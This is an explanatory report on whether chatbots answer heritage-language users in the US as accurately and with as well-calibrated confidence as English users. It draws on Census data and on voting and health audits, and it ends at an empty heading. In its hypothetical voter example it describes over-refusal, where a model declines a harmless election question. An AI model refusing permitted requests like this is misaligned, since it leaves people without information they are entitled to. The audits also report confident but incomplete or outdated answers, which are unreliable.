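# Whether language models are as truthful and well calibrated for heritage-language and diaspora users in the United States

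## Who are heritage-language users, and what do truthfulness and calibration mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in dozens of languages, but their developers train them on far more English than anything else. The same question can get a different answer in Spanish or Vietnamese than in English. Many people in the United States have reason to ask in another language. About 74.2 million residents aged five and over, 22.9% of that age group, spoke a language other than English at home in 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, a digest of Census data. The Migration Policy Institute's *Speakers of Languages Other than English in the United States* puts the 1980 number at 23.1 million. Do these people get answers as true as the ones English speakers get, and does a model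 sound less confident when it is more likely to be wrong? The answer depends partly on which people we mean and partly on what we count as a bad answer.

### Overlapping groups

A heritage language is a language other than the dominant one that a person learns at home or through family ties. In the United States the dominant language is English, so any other language learned this way qualifies, including Spanish and Navajo.

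Not everyone who speaks a heritage language is a "heritage speaker", a term that usually means someone who grew up with the language at home while school and most of public life were in English. A woman who moved from Hanoi to San Jose at forty speaks a heritage language in the American sense, but linguists would not normally call her a heritage speaker, because Vietnamese is her first and strongest language and she reads it easily. Her son, who grew up in San Jose, is a heritage speaker. Both are heritage-language users if they ask a chatbot questions in Vietnamese.

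A diaspora community consists of people who share a country of origin, live outside it, and keep ties to it through language, family or media. Members don't have to be fluent in the heritage language. A grandchild who speaks only English can still get much of her news from relatives' group chats. People can also have a heritage language without belonging to a diaspora, as Indigenous residents do.

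Limited English proficiency is an official category based on answers to the American Community Survey, which samples approximately 3 million housing units. The Census Bureau asks whether each person speaks a language other than English at home, which language it is, and how well the person speaks English: "very well", "well", "not well" or "not at all". Under the definition in the Migration Policy Institute's *State Language Data*, anyone aged five or over with an answer below "very well" has limited English proficiency. This threshold is high enough that someone who modestly rates her English as "well" is in the same category as someone who speaks none.

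The questions also cover only speech, while people mostly use chatbots by reading and typing. Nobody has to report how well they read English, or how well they speak, read or write the other language. People rate themselves, or the relative who fills in the form rates them. A man who speaks Korean only when he visits his parents can truthfully answer "no" to the first question and so be left out of the count of Korean speakers.

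### What the Census figures show

USAFacts lists ten languages with more than a million home speakers each in 2025. Among these, Hindi speakers most often report speaking English "very well" and Vietnamese speakers least often. For Spanish, the newest share is from 2024 and appears in a companion page, USAFacts' *How many people speak Spanish at home?* For Portuguese, the Portuguese American Journal's *Portuguese one of the most non-English languages spoken at home* (2026) relays the 2025 numbers. Older figures fill some gaps. Axios' *The most popular U.S. languages besides English and Spanish* (2025) has a 2017–2021 count for Vietnamese, and HispanicAd's *Nearly 68 Million People Spoke a Language Other Than English at Home*, a reprint of a Census Bureau article, has proficiency shares for 2019. In the table, the share with limited English proficiency is 100% minus the share who speak English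 "very well".

| Home language | Speakers aged 5 and over | Share with limited English proficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except English | 74.2 million (2025) | 36.9% (2025) | USAFacts |
| Spanish | 44.9 million (2025) | 41.1% (2024) | USAFacts; USAFacts |
| Chinese, including Mandarin and Cantonese | 3.8 million (2025) | 52% (2019) | USAFacts; HispanicAd |
| Tagalog, including Filipino | 2.0 million (2025) | 30% (2019) | USAFacts; HispanicAd |
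| Vietnamese | 1.5 million, with related languages (2017–2021) | 55.6% (2025) | Axios; USAFacts |
| Portuguese | 1.04 million (2025) | 32.8% (2025) | Portuguese American Journal |
| Hindi | over 1 million (2025) | 14.8% (2025) | USAFacts |

In 2019, the share was 35% for Arabic speakers, 57% for Vietnamese speakers and 39% for Spanish speakers. Only the Vietnamese and Spanish figures can be checked against newer data, and both have changed little, so the 2019 figures are probably still a fair guide.

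The 2025 figures work out to about 27.4 million people with limited English proficiency. KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) gives about 28.5 million for 2024. Both figures are a minority of those who speak a language other than English at home. The share varies widely by language, with the Vietnamese share nearly four times the Hindi one, so an average over "non-English speakers" is a poor guide to any particular community.

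Speakers of small languages are harder to count. The annual data sort answers into 42 languages and language groups, and combine Somali with Amharic and other Afro-Asiatic languages. The Census Bureau's *Detailed Languages Spoken at Home and Ability to Speak English* lists more languages, but it covers 2017–2021 and includes a warning that some languages may be missing because the sample included no households that speak them. Pooling five years of answers makes such estimates somewhat more stable. The Census Bureau (2026) plans to release the next five-year estimates, for 2021–2025, in January 2027.

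### Three users behind one label

A study of "Spanish-speaking users" can have very different people in view, and they stand to lose different things from a bad answer.

The first group is recent immigrants who depend on their home language. They write standard Spanish or Somali and read the model's replies easily, but have no good way to check them against an English source. If a model is less accurate in their language, they are fully exposed to its additional errors. Many people with limited English proficiency are in this position, but the category also includes long-settled residents and a nurse who speaks English "well".

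A bilingual user may ask about a tax form in English, because the form is in English, and about a child's fever in Tagalog, because he talks about children in Tagalog. He may also mix the two within a conversation or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Such users are common. Of people who speak a language other than English at home, 63.1% report speaking English "very well", and Axios notes that many use one language with family and English at work or school. Worse answers in Tagalog would harm this user only if he asked in Tagalog and didn't check them. But he needs to know that the answers differ in quality, and he couldn't tell that from a fluent Tagalog answer.

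Heritage speakers in the strict sense were raised in the US and understand the language better than they read or write it. One may follow her grandmother's Arabic perfectly but be unable to type it, or type it in Latin letters. Someone who grew up hearing Spanish may spell by ear, drop the accents and fill gaps with English words. These readers find formal prose difficult and are likely to miss a qualification in the middle of a long sentence. They often ask in English instead, perhaps on behalf of a parent, and translate the answer aloud. The model then doesn't use Spanish or Arabic, but the child passes on any mistake to a parent who cannot check it.

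About 32.8 million of the 74.2 million, or 44%, were born in the United States, according to the Migration Policy Institute. This is a loose proxy for the number of US-raised speakers. It includes small children and people who write the home language very well. It also counts anyone born in Puerto Rico, even someone who moved to Orlando at thirty with little English, but excludes someone who came from Manila at age two. Still, it is fairly clear that speakers who grow up in the United States tend to have stronger English. In Minnesota, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *What languages are most spoken in Minnesota homes?* found that school-age speakers of other languages, including Somali, were more fluent in English than adult speakers.

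Most research on language models changes the language of the prompt and recruits no heritage speakers. The prompts tend to be clean, standard text, often professionally translated from English. They resemble the writing of educated recent immigrants fairly well, but they resemble that of bilingual users only when those users keep to one language, and hardly resemble that of speakers raised in the US.

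### Four ways to fail a voter

Voting is a good test case because its rules are precise, vary by state and change. Naturalized citizens make up around one in ten eligible voters, according to Hennen's analysis for the Pew Research Center, *What We Know About Eligible Voters Who Are Naturalized U.S. Citizens* (2026). Of these voters, 76% speak English and another language, compared with 10.2% of US-born eligible voters, according to a local news report on the same analysis, *Most naturalized eligible voters speak English and another language, Pew finds* (2026).

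Suppose a heritage-language user tells a chatbot in Vietnamese that she isn't registered to vote and asks whether she can still vote in an election ten days away. In her fictional state, online and postal registration closed five days ago, but a citizen can still register in person at the county election office, up to and including election day, with proof of address. Two years ago, the law didn't allow anyone to register after the deadline.

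The model might reply that she can register online until election day, which was never true. Or it might reply that registration has closed, which was correct two years ago but is now outdated. The outdated answer is arguably more harmful because it gives her no reason to do anything, so she stays at home and never learns of the mistake. If she gets the false answer instead, she will go to a website that rejects her, and she may then ask again.

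A third reply would be that she can register in person at the county office through election day. This is correct, but it leaves out the proof of address she needs, and a clerk may send her home without it. This is an omission error, an answer that is correct at its core but lacks a condition, deadline or exception the user needs.

Finally, the model might decline to discuss elections and suggest that she contact the authorities. Declining a harmless request is an over-refusal. How much this harms her depends on what she finds when she follows the advice. According to USAFacts, the Voting Rights Act requires thirty states to provide voting materials in another language in at least one locality, so she may find a county page in Vietnamese or only one in English. A model that lacks current information can express honest doubt without refusing. A good reply would explain how late registration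 generally works and tell her to confirm the details with the county.

In research on language models, truthfulness commonly means not asserting falsehoods. By that definition, the refusal and the answer without the proof of address both score perfectly. Because a model can become more truthful by saying less, researchers pair truthfulness with informativeness, which measures whether the answer gives the user what she asked for. Both measures still depend on the answer key, so if the key is two years old, the outdated answer passes.

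Parallel prompts are the same question written in two or more languages, so that researchers can compare the answers pair by pair. The language gap is the difference in a measured result when the same model gets the same question in English and in another language. A model can have a gap of zero and still perform badly, for example by misinforming Vietnamese and English speakers equally often.

### Calibration, with a worked example

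All models make mistakes, so it matters whether users can tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers 70% confidence, about seventy of them are correct. The confidence may be a number the model writes out or a probability that researchers compute from its internal scores. Ordinary users mostly see it in the model's wording, through hedges such as "I think" and strengtheners such as "definitely".

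The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

In the formula, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Lower values are better, and zero is perfect.

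Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in Spanish. In each language it gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%. The counts of correct answers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Right at 90% confidence | Right at 60% confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48 of 60 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Spanish | 42 of 60 (70%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.22 |

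The model is overconfident in both languages, but its ECE is more than twice as high in Spanish. Its mean confidence is 78% in each language, while its accuracy falls from 68% in English to 56% in Spanish. When a model is overconfident in every bin, as here, ECE equals mean confidence minus overall accuracy, so the 12-point drop in accuracy raises ECE by exactly 12 points. A model can therefore be worse calibrated in Spanish just because it is less accurate and equally confident. If it had given the same Spanish answers with 70% and 35% confidence, its ECE would have been zero, with no change in accuracy.

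Someone who acts on every answer given with 90% confidence and double-checks the others will act on 12 wrong answers in English and 18 in Spanish. Acting on a model's wrong answer is called overreliance, and in this example the Spanish speaker does it more often while following the same sensible rule.

A well-known weakness of ECE is that a model that gave every English answer 68% confidence would score zero, the best possible result, even though its confidence would be useless for picking out the errors. Two other measures help. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.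 A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

On the invented data, the Brier score worsens from 0.206 in English to 0.266 in Spanish, while AUROC is about 0.67 in both. The model separates its better answers from its worse ones equally well in the two languages, but its confidence is too high in Spanish. Lowering that confidence uniformly could in principle correct the problem. A fall in AUROC would be worse, because a uniform reduction in confidence cannot restore the ability to tell good answers from bad.

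### Prompt language, inferred identity and available sources

When the voter's answer in Vietnamese differs from the one she would have had in English, there are at least three possible causes. The first is the language of the prompt. The model may interpret Vietnamese less accurately, or fail to give a fact in Vietnamese that it can state in English. The second is the identity that the model infers for the user. From her language, her name or a remark about her citizenship ceremony, it may infer that she is an immigrant and answer more simply, more cautiously or on the assumption that she cannot vote. The third is the Vietnamese sources available in the model's training data and in web search results. Some topics are data voids, meaning that little reliable material exists on them in a given language, so poor sources fill the search results. If the only Vietnamese page on late registration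 predates the change in the law, even a model that reads Vietnamese flawlessly will still give the outdated answer.

An experiment can vary the prompt's language, the identity the model infers for the user, or the sources the model draws on while holding the other two fixed. Adding the sentence "I became a citizen last year" to an English prompt changes only the inferred identity. Giving the model the same county leaflet for both an English and a Vietnamese question removes most of the difference in sources. An experiment that only translates the prompt measures all three effects together, because a question in Vietnamese also suggests a Vietnamese user and tends to call up Vietnamese pages.

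A bilingual user can get around a weakness in the model's Vietnamese, or a shortage of Vietnamese sources, by asking again in English, but switching languages will not help him if the model treats him differently because of his name. The same is true of the US-raised speaker who asks in English for her mother. The recent immigrant cannot switch to English at all.

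## Are practical answers less accurate in Spanish?

Chatbots answer voting questions less accurately in Spanish than in English. In June 2026 researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and online manipulation, put questions much like the Vietnamese-speaking voter's to six chatbots in both languages. They rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For health questions, some researchers found a small advantage for English, and others found no significant difference.

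All of these studies vary the language of the prompt, in ISD's case with carefully punctuated standard Spanish, and none tests heritage speakers.

### How the voting audit worked

The researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten states: Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Fifteen of each state's questions were practical. Seven of these were much the same in every state, such as whether one can vote by mail. The other eight concerned the state's own rules, such as how long an Arizona voter has to fix a ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. The team consulted current and former election officials to make sure voters really have these questions.

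Each of the remaining five questions was based on a false or disputed claim. One asked about "ballot harvesters", people who collect other voters' completed ballots, and how many Texas elections they had influenced without anyone finding out.

The researchers asked six models each question once in each language, for a total of 2,400 answers. In each language, 900 answers were to practical questions and 300 were to misleading ones. The researchers used the default models that consumers could use for free, turned on web search, and set the location of each query to the state in question.

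For every practical question, the team used official sources to compile a reference answer that included the relevant deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes. A language model compared each reply with the reference answer and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts gave the final ratings.

| Rating | What it means | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and clear | Current, correct and complete for what the question asks | 71% | 55% |
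| Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete | Correct at its core, but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline, lose a ballot or get turned away | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or verifiably inaccurate | Gives old rules as current, contradicts the reference, invents a requirement, or presents a conditional outcome as automatic | 12% | 18% |

The Spanish figure in the middle row is what remains after the other two. The English column adds up to 99% because of rounding.

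### Most of the loss is missing detail

About 64% of the decline, or ten of the 16 points, came from ambiguous, hedging or incomplete answers. Typically the Spanish answer was correct at its core but left out a deadline, some of the accepted documents, or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count once they have confirmed that the voter is eligible. These are omission errors, like the missing proof of address in the late-registration example. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so length doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation sometimes added to the problem by blurring terms that are distinct in election law, such as "polling place" and "county election office".

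Outdated or wrong answers account for the other six points. Out of 900 answers, there were roughly 160 of these in Spanish and 110 in English, so Spanish had about 50% more.

The rating scheme puts hedging and omission in the same category, even though expressing doubt about a recently changed rule may be appropriate, while leaving out a deadline fails the voter. Most of the ten points are probably real omissions, because an answer can refer the voter to an official source for specifics and still get the top rating, and de la Fuente and colleagues describe omission as the dominant failure in Spanish. But the published percentages don't separate omissions from hedging.

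All six models did worse in Spanish, by very different amounts.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | In Spanish | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% | 14 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

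The Spanish figures for Grok and Sonnet are the English figures minus the reported drop. The range for Gemini is inferred from the audit's findings that Gemini lost more than 20 points and was not among the four models that fell short on over 40% of Spanish prompts.

Models that score well in English don't always score well in Spanish. Gemini led Grok by 18 points in English but by well under ten in Spanish. Someone who chose Gemini for her Spanish-speaking mother after trying it in English would have overestimated its score by more than 20 points, compared with seven for GPT-5.5.

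de la Fuente and colleagues argue that the gap is unlikely to close by itself as models improve, because it comes mostly from omission and not from a lack of underlying knowledge. This seems only half right. An omission doesn't show that the model knew the missing fact, and the strongest model in the audit did have the smallest gap. But Gemini's result supports their practical advice, which is that developers should check separately whether answers in other languages are as complete as the English ones.

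### Can I vote by mail?

One of the audit's simplest questions was whether a voter can vote by mail in a given state. When asked in Spanish, the models gave a complete and accurate answer 42% of the time, 35 percentage points less often than in English. Muse Spark did so only for Arizona, and DeepSeek only for Colorado and Michigan.

A finding from Utah may help explain why such a basic question went badly. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only four of those explained what happens without it. Models seem to do better when the user knows which detail to ask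 about. People who don't know the system well, including many newly naturalized citizens, tend to ask broad questions like "Can I vote by mail?", which leave the model to select the conditions that matter.

The gap also varied by state and was widest in Minnesota, where 77% of answers were complete and accurate in English but only 50% were in Spanish. Pennsylvania had the highest share in English, at 82%, but only 57% in Spanish. There was no strong correlation between how many of a state's residents speak Spanish and how complete the answers were, so living among many other Spanish speakers doesn't appear to help.

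On some questions the models did badly in both languages. In Arizona, a voter whose signature doesn't match has five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix it. Every model except Gemini gave the older deadline of five business days. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that officials can't reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope is wrong or missing, but every model got this wrong in at least one language. These errors affect English speakers too, so they hardly show up in a comparison between languages.

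### Missing citations and false claims

Answers without citations did especially badly. Only a third of the uncited answers to practical questions were complete across both languages, and fewer than one in ten were complete in Spanish, so the English share must have been above a third. A missing citation probably means that the model didn't search the web and relied on its training. What the models learned about election rules in training therefore seems much less usable in Spanish, though the questions they answered without searching may also have differed between the languages.

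When models cited sources, the mix was similar in both languages. Government sites made up 60% of the 9,757 citations for practical questions. More citations didn't mean better answers. The two most accurate models overall were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources (95% of them governmental), and Gemini, which cited the most (38% governmental).

On the misleading questions, by contrast, the models refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Muse Spark did better in Spanish, refuting the claim in 82% of answers, against 76% in English. The models agreed outright with the claim in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones.

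A Spanish speaker is about as likely as an English speaker to be told that a rumor is false, but less likely to get a link she could use to convince a relative. One in six Spanish answers had no citations, compared with about 3% of English answers. Models referred the user to official sources in 69% of Spanish answers and 81% of English ones. Only about 2% of answers introduced new false claims, but these were twice as common in Spanish and came mostly from DeepSeek and Sonnet. Muse Spark's citations also shifted from news media to social media. News media made up 36% of its citations in English and 25% in Spanish, while social media made up 17% in English and 23% in Spanish.

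The equal refutation rates may hold only for well-known rumors. The models were best at refuting specific claims about past elections, which journalists have debunked many times, and weaker on vaguer worries. Five of the six gave no refutation when asked about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited ten leading chatbots for the company NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor* and did find a difference between languages, with more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, over half of the responses made a false claim or gave no real answer.

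These results don't necessarily conflict. NewsGuard asked about topics in the news, where state-controlled outlets supply much of the material in Russian and Chinese, while ISD asked about American elections, where fact-checks are plentiful. The models they tested were also about a year apart. ISD's result is encouraging for familiar election myths in Spanish, but it is probably weak evidence about new rumors or other languages.

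### How firm is the 16-point gap?

Chance is not a plausible explanation for it. The standard error of a difference is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if there were no real gap. If all 900 answers per language were independent, it would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{900} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{900}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points. The gap of 16 points is about seven times as large, and researchers usually take anything above two standard errors seriously.

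The answers were not independent, however. A hard question tends to be hard for all six models, so six answers to it carry less information than answers to six different questions. If all six models always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 150 answers per language, the standard error would be about 5.5 points, and the gap would be just under three standard errors. Seven of the questions also recur in every state, which lowers the effective number of answers further. But both languages share the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, which reduces the standard error. The gap is probably between three and seven standard errors.

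The audit's smaller differences are less certain. The rise in outdated or inaccurate answers from 12% to 18% is 3.6 standard errors if the answers were independent, but only about 1.5 in the extreme case. Each model gave 150 practical answers per language, so the drops for GPT-5.5 and Grok, at 1.8 standard errors each, could be partly due to chance. Muse Spark's drop is about four standard errors. With 300 misleading questions per language, the audit could easily have missed a real five-point difference in refutation rates.

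de la Fuente and colleagues also give two sizes for the main gap. They report 16 points in the summary and in most of the text, but 14 points in the passage that compares practical with misleading questions. The overall percentages of 71 and 55 support 16, and so do the drops for the six models, which average about 16. The 14 may simply be left over from an earlier draft.

The testing method also limits what readers can conclude from the number. The researchers ran each prompt only once, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time. They reached five of the six models through an API, the interface that software developers use, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. For the sixth, Muse Spark, analysts typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand and reset its memory between questions, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others.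 Every query was a single question, whereas a real user might well follow up by asking what they have to bring.

The team chose these states partly for their recent changes in the law, lawsuits and past controversies, and models tend to be out of date in such conditions. The figures of 71% and 55% are therefore probably worse than a national average would be. The effect on the gap is harder to guess, but if Spanish-language pages are updated more slowly when rules change, the gap would be smaller in states with stable laws.

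A few of the parallel prompts differ slightly between the two languages. The researchers asked in English why Colorado is against "cleaning" its voter rolls, but in Spanish why it refuses to "purgar" (purge) them. On early voting in Georgia, they asked in English how long the period lasts and in Spanish when it is. These differences are too few and too small to produce the 16-point gap.

Rating errors are a bigger concern, because raters could tell which answers were in Spanish, and this may have influenced them. The language model that first rated the answers may also have been less reliable in Spanish. To check for such errors, analysts independently reviewed 300 answers again, then compared another 300 side by side from the questions where the Spanish and English ratings differed most. The report doesn't give the rate of agreement, which would have shown how much error the ratings could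 contain.

### Why the 2024 test is not the start of a trend

Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes a smaller test, run before the 2024 presidential election, that found inaccurate information in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran the test with Factchequeado, a fact-checking organization for Latino communities. They asked five models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B) 25 questions that an Arizona voter might have. Two fact-checkers rated each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

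Five models and 25 questions give 125 answers per language, or 250 in total, which matches the published count. The percentages correspond to about 65 answers with errors in Spanish and 54 in English, a difference of 11. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{125} + \frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{125}} \approx 0.063$$

so the nine-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favor of Spanish to 21 points in favor of English. Even if the models had been equally accurate in both languages, a difference this large would turn up about one time in seven. Comparing the answers in pairs might narrow the interval, but grouping them by question could widen it again. Proof News also gives a second set of figures in its methods summary, half of the Spanish answers against 40% of the English ones, which makes little difference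 to the calculation.

The evidence for individual models is weaker still. Salomon and Burke (2024), in *Latino voters say they’re being targeted by AI-generated ads in Spanish*, singled out Llama 3, which got nearly two-thirds of its Spanish answers and roughly half of its English answers wrong. It gave only 25 answers in each language, so the difference is about four answers.

The examples are more informative than the percentages, because they show that Spanish led Llama 3 and Claude to assume the user was in another country. Arizona has "federal only" voters, who haven't given the state proof of citizenship and can vote only in federal elections. When the researchers asked in Spanish what the term means, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico, and Claude told the user to contact the authorities in her "country or region", with Mexico and Venezuela as examples. Both models also gave wrong answers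 in English, but those answers were about the United States. The ISD audit could hardly detect this problem, because its practical questions almost always named the state.

Whether the gap between Spanish and English answers grew or shrank between the two tests depends on the measure. The difference in answers with errors was 9 points in 2024, and the difference in complete and accurate answers was 16 points in 2026, so the gap seems to have grown. But the 2026 difference in outdated and inaccurate answers was 6 points, which suggests that the gap shrank. The ratio of Spanish to English errors, however, rose from about 1.2 in 2024 to 1.5 in 2026.

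None of these comparisons is sound. In 2024 a broken link was enough for an answer to count as inaccurate, but in 2026 broken links were not a criterion. The 2024 questions included contested topics such as public access to electronic vote records, and all were asked from the point of view of a voter in one state. The models, raters and method of access also differed. The difference was in the same direction in both tests, and the 2024 raters also noticed more omissions in Spanish from three of the five models.

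### Other voting audits, in English

Several organizations tested chatbots on American elections before the 2026 midterms but reported no comparison between languages. They found error rates ranging from zero to more than a third.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which reports error rates at the low end of the range, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses. But partway through the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be false. ChatGPT's improvement is more meaningful, though it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses and left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers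 about races for governor.

At the high end, a study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, found errors in one in three answers when its researchers posed as people who believed in election conspiracy theories. But every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning, its vice president Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. That agrees with ISD's finding that models handle well-known myths better than routine details.

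The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the test most similar to the ISD audit, asking seven chatbots real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate. The corresponding English figure in the ISD audit was 12%. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

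This study also bears on whether API results apply to consumer apps. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the API and the website and found them similar. This gives some support to ISD's method, but the comparison covered only one model and apparently did not include Spanish.

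Error rates vary widely mostly because the audits used different questions and standards. A question about the date of the general election is much easier than one about what happens to a provisional ballot cast in the wrong precinct. A Spanish error rate from one study therefore can't be compared with an English rate from another, and among these 2026 audits only ISD's reported both.

### Health answers show a smaller and less consistent gap

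There is little evidence on health answers in Spanish. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions* rated answers from six popular chatbots and found their quality good, with a mean of 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 3.6). Earlier studies of English cancer questions reported similar scores, but different teams produced them using different questions, so the comparison can't reveal a moderate gap between the languages. The Spanish answers scored low on actionability, which is how well an answer helps the patient take the next step. An earlier study found the same weakness in English. In the voting results, too, answers were often right but hard to act on.

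In an older comparison, Jin and colleagues tested models in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish and got the best answers in English, according to *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*. In that paper's own test, on drug doses for older patients with weak kidneys, nearly all chatbots scored higher in English than in German. German has abundant medical literature, so the gap suggests that a large supply of text doesn't remove the problem entirely. But dosing for kidney patients is a clinician's question, and families are more likely to ask about a fever or a rash.

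More direct tests in Chinese and Arabic have had mixed results. For questions about heart disease, *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness between English and Chinese answers from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini. The only significant difference was that Gemini's answers were more consistently easy to understand in Chinese. For dental emergencies, *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* found English answers slightly but significantly more accurate than Arabic and Chinese ones.

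Adjusting diabetes medication for the Ramadan fast is an issue for many Arabic-speaking and Somali families in the US. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared 138 English and 138 Arabic answers on this topic from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini with international guidelines.

| Rating against the guidelines | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Fully in line | 106 (76.8%) | 107 (77.5%) |
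| Partly in line | 21 (15.2%) | 12 (8.7%) |
| Harmful or contradictory | 11 (8.0%) | 19 (13.8%) |

The researchers found no significant effect of language on accuracy, completeness or safety. The share of fully correct answers was practically equal in the two languages, and ChatGPT did better in Arabic (82.6%) than in English (69.6%). With this many answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between languages is about ten points either way. A deficit as large as the 16 points in the voting audit is therefore unlikely here, but a deficit of five or eight points is still plausible.

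The bottom row is more worrying. Arabic had eight more harmful or contradictory answers than English, and the safety test fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). This could be chance, but there is a real possibility that the study was too small to detect a difference in rare, dangerous answers. The bottom row matters far more than the top one to a patient on insulin. A study with several times as many answers could show whether the difference is real.

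The gap may be smaller for health than for voting because the right treatment for a disease is much the same across countries, and doctors write about it in many languages. The deadline for fixing a ballot signature in Arizona applies only there, changes with the law, and appears mostly in English. The grading standards also differ, since ISD marked down answers for omissions that a medical rater might have accepted. If the first explanation is right, health questions that depend on American institutions, such as who qualifies for Medicaid or what an emergency room may charge, should show a gap closer to the one for voting. The health studies described here mostly concern medical facts, so they don't test this.

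What a person would use instead of the chatbot also matters. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* found that Romanian websites covered autism less fully than English ones. Chatbots prompted point by point gave more accurate information than the websites, particularly in Romanian. A parent who reads only Romanian might therefore be better off with a chatbot, even if it does somewhat worse in Romanian than in English. The same may be true of smaller heritage languages in the US, if models are competent in them at all.

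None of these voting or health studies covers Vietnamese, Tagalog, Korean or Somali. De la Fuente and colleagues expect their findings to apply to languages other than Spanish, which is reasonable, but their audit did not test this. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) still described systematic bilingual evaluations as limited. Knowledge tests cover many more languages (see "Do knowledge tests show the same gap across languages?"), but they consist mostly of exam questions.

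### Immigration and legal answers

Voting rules are law, so the voting audits are also indirect evidence about legal questions. Several models' answers suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that models often gave definite answers when the correct answer depended on the circumstances, which would be at least as risky for questions about a visa or an eviction.

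But the 16-point gap is a poor estimate of the gap for immigration or legal answers. Elections get a lot of official guidance and news coverage, and the researchers warn that models may do worse on civic procedures that get less attention. That would lower accuracy in both languages. The gap could widen if the available guidance is mostly in English, or narrow where legal aid groups have published good material in Spanish for years. An immigration answer also depends on facts about the person, such as how she entered the country and whether she has ever missed a hearing. A single-question test can't show whether a model asks for those facts as reliably in Spanish as in English, and she could lose her case if one is left out.

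## Do knowledge tests show the same gap across languages?

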